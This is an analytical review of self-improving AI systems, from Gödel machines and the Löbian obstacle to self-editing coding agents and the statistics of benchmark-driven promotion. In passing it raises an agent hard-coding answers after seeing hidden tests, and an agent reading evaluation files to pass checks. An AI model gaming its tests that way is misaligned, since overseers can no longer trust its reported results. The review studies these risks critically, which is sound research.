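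His global optimality theorem follows almost directly from this condition. When the machine makes a rewrite based on such a proof, starting the new program has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The machine therefore won't accept a small improvement that would prevent a larger one later. It can also rewrite the proof searcher, but only if the effects on all later rewrites make this worthwhile.

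The theorem shows that the rewrite is "globally optimal" only compared with what the current searcher would find by continuing, so a machine with weak axioms could remain far from the best possible program. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they wrongly state that a robot's battery never runs down, the machine might correctly prove from them that it should delete its recharging routine.

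The design does address one worry behind the safety version of the thesis, that a system's goals might drift as it rewrites itself. A Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the current one. This helps only if the designers specified the original goals correctly.

### Why nobody has built a complete one

One reason is the time it takes to find proofs. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, giving less to longer ones. If there are ten instructions to choose from, a program of 15 instructions gets about one part in 10¹⁵ of the time. Even if that program needs only 1,000 steps, the searcher may take around 10¹⁸ steps to finish it, or about 30 years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in its order of complexity because the factor of 10¹⁵ stays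 the same however hard the problem is. In principle the machine can rewrite its searcher to remove such delays, but it has to find the first proof at the slow rate. He ends by asking which theorems designers should supply so that a practical machine would not have to start from scratch.

The machine also needs a formal model of its environment. Such a model is easy to write for chess, but for a coding agent it would have to cover what users want and how a base model with billions of weights responds to instructions. Nobody knows how to write axioms that could be used to prove that rewording a prompt will help the agent fix more bugs.

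Schmidhuber replied that the axioms can describe a range of possible environments and their probabilities, and that the machine needs to prove only a claim about expected reward. Since the machine can record observations as lines in a proof, it could also reason from test results. This is a good answer in principle, but the proof is only as reliable as the probabilities, which somebody still has to supply.

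Some improvements also can't be proved to be improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine has to ignore changes whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber wasn't worried, because he thought humans couldn't do much with such changes either. But engineers adopt changes on good evidence without proof, as Google did when it installed AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule.

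### Trusting a successor that uses the same axioms

A further difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. Imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal. It is considering whether to hand over to a faster successor with the same goal, the same rule and the same axioms. The natural argument for doing so is:

1. The successor will act only if it has a proof that the action serves the goal.
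2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
3. Therefore the successor's actions will serve the goal.

The agent can't prove step 2 because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about any formal system that includes enough arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove this for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent system can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. The agent could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would need a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less.

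*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why it is harder for an agent to approve a successor than a single action. The agent can check a finished proof that one particular action is safe, but to hand over control, it has to affirm every judgement that the successor might ever make.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, MIRI, 2014) studies a formal model of this kind. A naive design may leave the agent unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites, a problem the paper calls the Löbian obstacle. Other naive designs reason incorrectly and fall into what it calls the procrastination paradox. For example, suppose an agent has to press a button, but can do it on any day. It doesn't press the button today because it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button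 gets pressed. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. *Vingean Reflection*, by the same researchers, considers how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

The obstacle affects some of the simplest rewrites. Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort. But if the benefit is that the machine finds later rewrites sooner, it has to prove that those rewrites will be good, which again depends on whether its own proofs are reliable.

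*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests one partial solution, which is to let the successor think but not act, as a theorem-proving assistant. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. This logical argument gives some support to the architectural version of the thesis, but it applies only to agents that insist on proof.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of requiring certainty, an observation that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits to Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, but these results are about idealised agents and don't supply a check that an engineer could run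 on a patch.

### Keeping the changes that pay

Practical systems have largely replaced proof with statistical approximations, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after a design that required proof that each change was useful, but it tests its changes on benchmarks instead.

In the 1990s Schmidhuber and his colleagues used a simple form of testing called the success-story algorithm. It applies to a learner that can change its own way of learning, and it undoes any change that hasn't led to faster reward:

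1. The learner acts, collects rewards and modifies itself from time to time. It keeps a record that allows it to reverse each modification.
2. At certain moments, which the learner itself helps to choose, the algorithm stops it and looks back over its life.
3. The algorithm undoes modifications that reward has not sped up since, and the learner continues from what is left.

Suppose a learner earns 100 units of reward in its first 100 hours and then makes change A. It earns 150 in the next 100 hours, makes change B, and earns 120 in the 100 hours after that. It has averaged 1.35 units an hour since A, compared with 1.23 over its whole life, so the algorithm keeps A. It has averaged only 1.2 since B, so the algorithm undoes B.

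The method credits a change for its immediate effect and for the rewards from any later changes it helped the learner find. This suits a self-modifying system, where a change to the improver may do nothing useful until the improver has made several more changes. Schmidhuber reports that learners of this kind solved a complex task in a partly hidden environment larger than most in the literature of the time.

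But the learner has only one life, so the algorithm can't compare it with a copy that never made the change. If its tasks happened to get harder after hour 200, the algorithm would count that against B, and if they got easier, it might keep a useless change. Schmidhuber also pointed out that fully testing behaviour meant to last a lifetime would take a lifetime, leaving no time to test an alternative. He saw proof as a way to avoid such tests.

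Developers of current agents have an easier option, which is to copy an agent, change one copy and run both on the same short tasks. This removes much of the confusion caused by changing circumstances, but it reveals little about effects that take longer to appear, and noise in the results remains a problem.

### Progress without any improvement

An agent's score varies by chance, because the base model may answer differently on each run and a test set contains only a sample of possible tasks. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates how this variation affects a self-improvement loop whose proposals are all useless.

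Their imaginary loop scores the starting system once, then scores N proposals one at a time, accepting each one that scores higher than the current version. Every version is in fact equally good, and the scores differ only because of independent, identically distributed random errors.

A proposal wins only if it has the highest score so far. The first proposal competes with the starting system, so its chance is 1/2. The second has to beat two earlier scores, and because all three are equally likely to be highest, its chance is 1/3. The 99th proposal is the hundredth version tested, so its chance is 1/100. The expected number of accepted changes is the sum of these chances:

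1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

With 25 proposals the sum is 2.9, and with 1,000 it is 6.5.

The reported score rises even when none of the changes help, because the loop keeps the luckiest of 100 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose each version has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks, independently every time. The standard deviation is then five percentage points, so a useless loop would appear to raise its score from 50% to about 63%. Its expected gain on held-out tasks would be zero.

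The main AIDE² run accepted seven of 99 proposals under a rule similar to the one in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's calculation. A loop that followed their rule and proposed only useless changes would accept seven or more about 11% of the time, so the seven acceptances could be luck. The slowdown during the run doesn't show that real improvements were getting harder to find, either. AIDE² accepted two changes in its first six steps and five in the next 79, but a loop proposing only useless changes would also slow down, with 1.6 and 2.4 expected acceptances over the same periods. The final agent's good results on held-out benchmarks are better evidence of improvement, since luck on the original tasks wouldn't carry over to them.

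Chen, Zhu and Zheng present the calculation as a reference point, not as an estimate for real loops. Versions tested on the same tasks tend to have similar errors in their scores, because a set that happens to be easy raises them all. If the errors were identical, a useless proposal would never score higher than the current version. A loop that requires a minimum gain will also accept fewer changes.

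The calculation also applies to improvers that don't modify themselves, but wrongly accepting an edit can do more harm in a self-modifying system, because the edited agent may propose the next one.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest protection is to test the final system on held-out tasks, which removes the illusory gain from the reported result. The loop can still accept bad changes along the way, and the test doesn't identify which accepted changes helped. The tasks also stop being held out once developers use the result to choose a version, for example by going back to an earlier one.

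Using fresh tasks in every round would require many tasks and still wouldn't keep useless changes out. Testing 99 proposals on 100 new tasks each would take 9,900 tasks. If the loop retested both versions on the new tasks, it would no longer build on one lucky score. But if it accepted any winner, each useless proposal would still have about an even chance of being accepted. If all 99 were useless, the loop would accept around 50 of them by luck.

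Testing on new tasks doesn't correct for a biased judge. Suppose the language model that scores answers during the search gives longer ones higher scores, and the final agent has gained six points just by writing more. A second judge with half this bias will overstate the gain by three points, even on new tasks. An independent check, such as running the code, avoids this problem but isn't available for every kind of work.

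Developers can reduce noise by scoring each version several times and averaging the results. Four runs halve the random error at four times the cost, and a hundred runs cut the error to a tenth. In a useless loop with independent errors, averaging shrinks the apparent gain but leaves the expected number of accepted changes at 4.2, because some version still has to score highest. Repeated runs also don't correct for a test set that happens to favour one version. Developers can also rerun the whole loop with shuffled feedback, which measures the illusory gain directly but can double the cost of the experiment.

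Statistical promotion rules require stronger evidence than a higher score before accepting a change. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule called REUSE, which lets a loop use one evaluation set many times. At an error level of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every change the loop accepts in the entire run is a real improvement on average.

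Ordinary corrections for running many tests can't guarantee this, because they assume that nobody used the evaluation data to design the candidates. A proposer that receives its scores can gradually fit its changes to the quirks of the test set. REUSE therefore tells the proposer only which candidate won, if any. The proposer can still get detailed feedback from a separate development set.

Even these bare decisions reveal something about the evaluation set, so the rule allows for every possible sequence of decisions. With K candidates in each round, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories with p promotions before round t, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with promotions. For any one history, the evaluation data had no further influence on the candidates, so an ordinary statistical test is valid. REUSE divides the permitted error among all the possible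 histories and tests.

With eight candidates a round and an overall error level of 5%, the allowance for each comparison falls from about 0.16% in the first round to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in round 100, after three promotions. If two versions differ on a tenth of 2,000 evaluation tasks, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 percentage points to about 6. With 10,000 tasks, it rises from about 1.2 to about 2.7. A loop that advances by many small steps could easily miss real improvements.

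Sun and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of rules, the standard of evidence has to get stricter in roughly this way. They construct a proposer that attaches irrelevant features to small but real improvements and, without ever seeing a score, records which changes the rule accepts. The features in the accepted changes tend to be the ones that happen to suit the evaluation set. The proposer then combines these features into a change with no real value, which will almost certainly pass if the rule hasn't become strict enough.

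In their experiment, a small language model proposed up to eight changes a round to a program that classifies types of forest cover, for 200 rounds. They ran each promotion method 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 times with 10,000, and checked the accepted changes on another 50,000. With the smaller evaluation set, the results included:

| Method | Changes accepted per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final improvement |
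|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best-scoring candidate | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Population search modelled on AlphaEvolve | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 points |
| Error allowance split evenly among all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

A false promotion is an accepted change that brought no improvement on the 50,000 examples. The population search made 89 false promotions, 20.7% of the changes it accepted, while REUSE made none. The even split also made none, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary to avoid false promotions. But the even split missed most of the available improvement. REUSE may have done better because it accepts much weaker evidence in the first few rounds.

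The simplest method made 75 false promotions but did as well as REUSE in the end. On this task, REUSE mainly provided confidence in each accepted change, and a developer who cared only about the final product would have gained almost nothing from it. The experiment didn't test whether false promotions do more harm in a self-modifying system, because the language model that proposed the changes was not itself modified.

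The guarantee holds for any proposer, including one that rewrites itself, if the evaluation tasks represent the work it will do and it learns nothing about them except the decisions. An agent that can find the evaluation files on its own computer breaks the second condition. A change can also raise the average score while making the agent worse at something rare but important. Sun and colleagues leave controlling other measures, such as safety and cost, to future work.

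## Coding agents that edit their own source code

Since 2025, several research groups have run loops in which coding agents repeatedly edit their own harnesses while the base model stays frozen. In a typical round, a language model reads logs of tasks that one version of the agent failed and proposes one change, such as a better way of searching files. The agent makes the change in a copy of its own repository. The new version then attempts benchmark tasks, and if it still works, the loop archives it with its score.

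EURISKO worked in a broadly similar way, but with these coding agents, a model trained on human code proposes the changes, and a benchmark replaces Lenat's morning inspections.

### What SWE-bench Verified measures

Most of the published scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and a written description of a problem, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the agent can't see. Human developers checked that each description contains enough information to solve the problem, as Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent repairs existing Python software. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that tests cover only selected behaviour, and that passing them doesn't establish that a repair is secure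 or well written.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder reported the reasons in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that always wrote correct code might score only about 84%.

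These faults harm rankings of models more than before-and-after comparisons. A self-editing agent uses the same base model and takes the same tests at the start and end of a run, so neither fault easily explains a rise in its score from 20% to 50%. The faults matter more near the top of the scale, where a difference of a few points may depend on which flawed tests an agent happens to pass.

Running all 500 problems after every edit would be expensive, so the loops use subsets, often of 50 or 60 problems. With 50 problems, the score of an agent whose true success rate is 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

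### SICA

Robeyns and colleagues call their agent SICA, short for self-improving coding agent. It ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini for harder reasoning. The starting harness already had a main agent that delegated work to sub-agents and a separate model that checked every 30 seconds whether any of them had got stuck, but its only editing tool overwrote the whole file.

In each round, the highest-scoring version so far studies the archive, picks an improvement and implements it, which takes about an hour. Half of a version's score depends on solving the task, a quarter on how far the cost stays below $10, and a quarter on how far the time stays below five minutes. A version that fails instantly and for free therefore scores 0.5, about the same as one that succeeds after spending $10 and nearly five minutes. An agent that runs out of time loses half its score.

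The run lasted 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. The success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% at the start to 53% in round 14, and was 51% in the final round. Progress was uneven, with the rate reaching 38% in round 4, falling to 27% in round 8, jumping to 47% in round 9 and dropping back to 27% in round 13. Chance probably explains some of these swings, but the overall rise of more than 30 points is too large to be luck.

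Many of SICA's useful edits were to its tools. It soon wrote editors that could change a range of lines or apply a list of changes. In round 9 it added a tool that analyses the structure of Python code to find where a function or variable is defined. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style programming problems, rose only from 65% to 71%, probably because those problems depend more on reasoning than on navigating a large project.

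A second experiment supports that explanation. Robeyns and colleagues ran the loop on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found little improvement. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on these tests, while the starting agent averaged 76% across the two, so the harness was lowering the model's performance. In many runs the main agent passed the question to o3-mini, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning aids SICA added may have interrupted the model's own chain of thought.

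SICA's developers also had trouble getting new ideas out of the agent. Early suggestions shaped later ones, so a poor start, such as a fixation on caching open files, could lower the quality of everything that followed. They didn't run a comparison in which a fixed agent made the edits, so we can't tell how much SICA gained from being its own editor.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues made that comparison in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They started with a simpler agent that had only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The loop ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

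Each improvement involves two models. OpenAI's o1 reads the agent's code, the log of a failed task and the hidden tests for that task. It then follows a fixed prompt to describe one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request in its own repository. The process can therefore change how the agent writes code, but not the part of the improver that decides what to change. Showing o1 the hidden tests might have led to edits that hard-coded the answers, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes and found no sign of this.

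The loop keeps every new agent that still runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen. It then chooses the next parent at random, with probabilities proportional to this weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the agent's success rate and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the loop is almost three times as likely to choose it. This helps the search leave a dead end. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

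To save money, the loop tests each new agent on ten tasks, then on another 50 if the agent can still edit code. It tests only the strongest agents on a further 140. Even so, the SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues also used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in languages including C++, Rust and Python, with o3-mini solving the tasks. They compared the full system with three reduced versions:

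| Version | SWE-bench Verified subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Loop always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Loop keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, so that the improver never changed, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points. The full system gained 30, so nearly two-thirds of its gain was possible without self-modification. Self-modification may well account for the other 11 points, but this is less certain because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. We don't know how much the reduced versions' scores would vary between runs.

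The archive of old versions made a bigger difference than self-modification did. Without it, one bad edit handicapped all the later ones, and the agent gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. Bad edits were common even in the full system, where only 51% of new agents could still edit code. This is good evidence for the fragility argument. It is also good evidence for the standard reply, because a simple check and the archive were enough to keep the search going. It is weaker evidence about subtle damage, which a check of basic editing would miss.

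As with SICA, the successful edits were to tools and workflow. They let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace a particular string. They also let it attempt a task several times, use what it learned from earlier attempts, and have another model choose the best solution.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. The starting agent scored about 14% on both. The gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5, as one would expect if some of the selected edits had scored well by luck or suited only the tasks in the subset. The SWE-bench subset was also narrow. Of the first 60 tasks, 35 came from Django, a web framework, and 25 from Sphinx, a documentation generator.

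Some improvements carried over to other benchmarks, base models and programming languages. The harness evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. It also raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the base model, and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. A version evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

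Other transfers were much weaker. The harness that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score by only 4.5 points. On Polyglot itself, it barely helped other base models, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but gains of about one point are weak support. More likely, many of the Polyglot edits compensated for weaknesses particular to o3-mini.

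### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to edit next based on the combined performance of each agent's descendants rather than the agent's own score. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this: under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate the Gödel machine's behaviour without finding proofs. In real runs, the system can only estimate that value.

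To deal with that uncertainty, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* uses a standard method called Thompson sampling, which draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that fits the results so far, then picks the agent with the highest draw. If one agent's descendants have solved 30 of 60 tasks, its draws will usually fall between 40% and 60%. Draws for another agent, whose descendants have solved two of four, could easily be as low as 20% or as high as 80%. The search will therefore sometimes pick the second agent, which provides more data about it.

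The Huxley-Gödel Machine's new rule saved a lot of computing time but had little effect on scores. Xia and colleagues list earlier results on the same 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. SICA solved 30 (50.0%), the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 (53.3%) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 34 (56.7%). A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search took 512 hours of computing, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

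Its harness also transferred well in one test. Wang and colleagues evolved it with GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench Verified, then ran it with GPT-5 on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, where it matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents.

### Making tools during a task

Live-SWE-agent writes new tools while it works on a problem, so it needs no search in advance. Each tool is a script that the agent saves and runs. Xia and colleagues built Live-SWE-agent on mini-SWE-agent, a hand-written agent of about 100 lines that can only run shell commands. They added instructions for making tools and a reminder after every step to consider whether a new tool would help.

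Some of the scripts are general, such as an editor that warns the agent when the text it is trying to replace isn't in the file. A common shell command for the same job gives no warning, so an agent can proceed as if a failed edit had worked. Other scripts suit a single problem, such as one that displays library catalogue records stored in a specialised format.

The agent discards these tools when the task ends, so it doesn't modify itself if self-modification means a lasting change. Zhou and colleagues use a broader definition that covers updates reused within a single task. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later tasks, which would be a lasting change. The experiment is useful here mainly because it compares an agent that extends its own harness with hand-built agents on the same base models.

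With Claude Sonnet 4.5, mini-SWE-agent solved 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified and Live-SWE-agent solved 75.4%. The average cost per task rose from $0.56 to $0.68. With GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains were between 3.2 and 3.4 percentage points. Xia and colleagues also tested Live-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public problems in four programming languages. It solved 45.8% of them, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent, a hand-built agent of nearly 7,000 lines that used the same model.

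In a smaller experiment on 50 problems, tool-making raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 62% to 76%. This 14-point gain is about three times the 4.8 points found on the full benchmark, so subsets of this size can evidently exaggerate an effect. When Xia and colleagues kept the instructions to make tools but left out the reminder after each step, the score on the 50 problems rose only to 64%.

Writing their own tools helped the strong models but hurt a weak one, GPT-5 nano. Its score fell from 44% to 14% because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. This fits the view that earlier self-modifying systems failed because they were bad at proposing changes.

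### Choosing edits by reading them

Benchmarks account for much of the cost of these searches, and a loop that selects on a small set of tasks may end up with edits that suit only those tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, published in November, tried doing without them. Their method, ELITE, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the agent's source code and a short history of past edits, then proposes seven improvements.
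2. The loop implements each one separately, starting from the same parent, which gives seven new agents.
3. Automatic checks discard agents that don't run or that have changed files they shouldn't.
4. The model compares the remaining agents' code. It looks for mechanisms that work well together and ones that conflict, overlap or are incomplete.
5. It writes one new agent that combines a compatible set of mechanisms.
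6. The new agent replaces the parent if it passes a stricter set of checks.

In one case, one edit let the agent read very long output from a command and another let it see whether the command had failed, but neither version did both. A tool combining the two edits returned all 100,000 lines of a test output along with the correct error code.

Ren and colleagues ran ELITE for ten rounds and also reran the two Gödel machines from the same starting agent. The table gives results with the base model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each system's scores are averages of three runs, as are ELITE's time and cost, but the times and costs of the two Gödel machines come from their first runs only:

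| System | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified subset | Polyglot subset | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

The two Gödel machines used the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches. They gained more than 26 points on those tasks, but almost nothing on the other two benchmarks, which were held out. ELITE gained nearly as much on the 60 tasks without using any results from them, and kept part of its gain on the held-out benchmarks. Selection seems to have favoured edits that suit the test set. A variant of ELITE also suggests this, though it was run only once. When the loop tested the seven agents on 30 of the tasks and kept the best, instead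 of combining them, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7%, but it did worse than ordinary ELITE on both held-out benchmarks.

With another base model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the pattern was less clear. On SWE-bench Verified, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine each gained six points, and ELITE gained about nine. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing, the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained eight points, and ELITE gained about eleven. The reruns were also much smaller than the original experiments. At the reported speeds, the Darwin Gödel Machine made only about 25 edits in the DeepSeek run, compared with 80 in 2025, so these results don't show what it could do in a full-size run.

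ELITE still needs a minimal evaluator. Without the automatic checks, its average score on SWE-bench Pro fell to 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's, and it did much worse than the starting agent on the held-out benchmarks. The checks also don't measure whether an edit helps. One of the seven agents in an early round passed only 3.3% of the tasks, and two of the five accepted updates in that run lowered the score. Anyone using ELITE in practice would probably want to run a benchmark before installing the result.

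### Why a weak start makes the gain look bigger

The gains reported for self-editing agents depend heavily on what the designers left out at the start. Suppose that a tool for replacing text inside a file raises an agent's score from 20% to 40%, and that several other edits then raise it to 50%. A run that starts without the tool would show a gain of 30 points, while a run that starts with it would show a gain of only 10, even though both end with the same agent.

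SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both began without such a tool. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that their five-minute limit may also have kept SICA's first scores below what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could normally achieve, and that much of the early gain came from faster editing and lower cost. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting harness seems to have severely limited the models' performance. In that harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20% and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59.5% in the evolved harness.

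Comparisons with hand-built agents avoid most of this problem. Zhang and colleagues found that their best agent was about as good on SWE-bench Verified as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but worse than the best proprietary ones. On Polyglot it did far better than Aider, an open-source agent that people had developed and tested against that benchmark for over a year. So the loop could start with a poor agent and catch up with the work of skilled engineers.

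A good starting agent leaves less room for improvement, but self-editing can still improve it. Live-SWE-agent gained three to five points on SWE-bench Verified over mini-SWE-agent. Ren and colleagues also started ELITE from mini-SWE-agent, using Claude Opus 5.5. After ten rounds and six accepted updates, it solved 50 of the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro (83.3%), up from 43 (71.7%). It also gained eight points on SWE-bench Verified and six on Polyglot. This is one run on small subsets, but it is the best evidence so far that a self-editing agent can improve on a good hand-built harness for a recent model, because no benchmark results influenced the choice of edits.

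### Better tools for the same model

These experiments show that self-modifying systems can produce useful results. Agents can find and fix real faults in their own harnesses, and some of the fixes help with other models and tasks. But the edits are mostly ordinary software engineering. Hand-built agents such as SWE-agent already had special tools for viewing and editing files, and engineers had long known that making several attempts and choosing the best one helps. With the loops, people didn't have to work out which of these features a particular agent lacked.

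The base model's weights never changed, which probably limits how much such edits can improve an agent. A better harness removes obstacles between the model and the task, and there may not be many large ones. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points. In SICA's mathematics and science experiment, where there was little for a harness to do, the loop produced almost no improvement.

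For someone deciding what research to fund, the most informative result is still that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 39% when the starting agent made every edit. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from having a capable model work on the harness at all, which a fixed improver can do. The version that edited itself reached 50%, but its run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the fixed improver, so the extra spending may explain some of the 11-point difference.

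## Whether the same computation would do as well without self-modification

A loop that edits an agent makes many calls to the base model, and agents often do better simply because they get more tries. To show that self-modification is worth the money, a study therefore has to compare it with the unmodified agent given the same budget for extra attempts or a longer search. The reduced versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine don't provide this comparison, because each was still a loop that edited agents. At 50 cents an attempt, the $22,000 spent on the main run would have paid for 220 attempts by the starting agent at each of 200 tasks.

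Extra attempts can greatly increase an agent's chance of solving a task. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 and attempts are independent, at least one of four succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76. Three more attempts with the old harness would therefore help more than an edit that doubled the agent's success rate on a single attempt to 0.6, even though such an edit would look impressive on a benchmark.

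However, the 0.76 is only the chance that at least one of the four is right, and something still has to pick it out. A good set of tests can do that, but a random choice would bring the success rate back to 0.3. A vote works if the agent gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If its wrong attempts all give the same answer, the right answer wins a vote of five only 16% of the time.

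In practice, repeated attempts at a task aren't independent. If an agent always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the others, a hundred attempts are no better than one. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave 55 real software problems to 30 agents built on Claude models. On 23 of the problems, more than half of the agents failed, so a majority vote would have failed too.

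How well repeated attempts work also depends on the task. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that, given the same budget, independent attempts at competitive programming problems consistently beat an agent that kept refining its work. The paper doesn't extend this finding to ordinary software engineering, where an agent can learn from exploring a project and running its code.

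### Editing the harness or trying again

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared harness editing with repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. This benchmark has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as repairing a damaged database. Every method started from the same minimal harness and could make five attempts at each task:

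1. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts.
2. Sequential refinement shows the agent a summary of its last attempt before each new one.
3. Harness evolution rewrites one harness for all the tasks after each round, using the logs from every task.
4. Harness scaling rewrites a separate harness for each task.

The experiment used three base models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini), and the same model solved the tasks and proposed the edits. In one version, the agents never saw the benchmark's tests, so the model had to judge its own work. In the other, the tests provided feedback and identified any successful attempt. The table gives averages over the three models:

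| Method | Without tests | With tests, at least one success in five |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In both versions, one of the simple methods did best. When the tests were available, a single attempt with the evolved harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, only two percentage points more than with the original, so most of the rise to 79.0% came from having five attempts. The comparison slightly favours the harness-editing methods because it leaves out the computation used to write the edits.

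Harness evolution trailed parallel sampling almost entirely because of its results with GPT-5.4 mini, where it scored 64.6% and parallel sampling scored 74.1%. With the two stronger models, the methods scored about the same. This fits the view that weak models propose poor edits, but even the strong models gained no clear advantage from editing. When Wang and colleagues doubled the budget for Claude Opus 4.6, harness scaling scored slightly higher than sequential refinement (94.4% to 93.1%), but the difference could easily be chance.

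They also tested whether an evolved harness helps with new tasks. They used 45 tasks for the search and ten to choose a harness, and held out the other 34, on which the original and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2%. A test with so few tasks could have missed a gain of a few points, but there was no sign of a large one.

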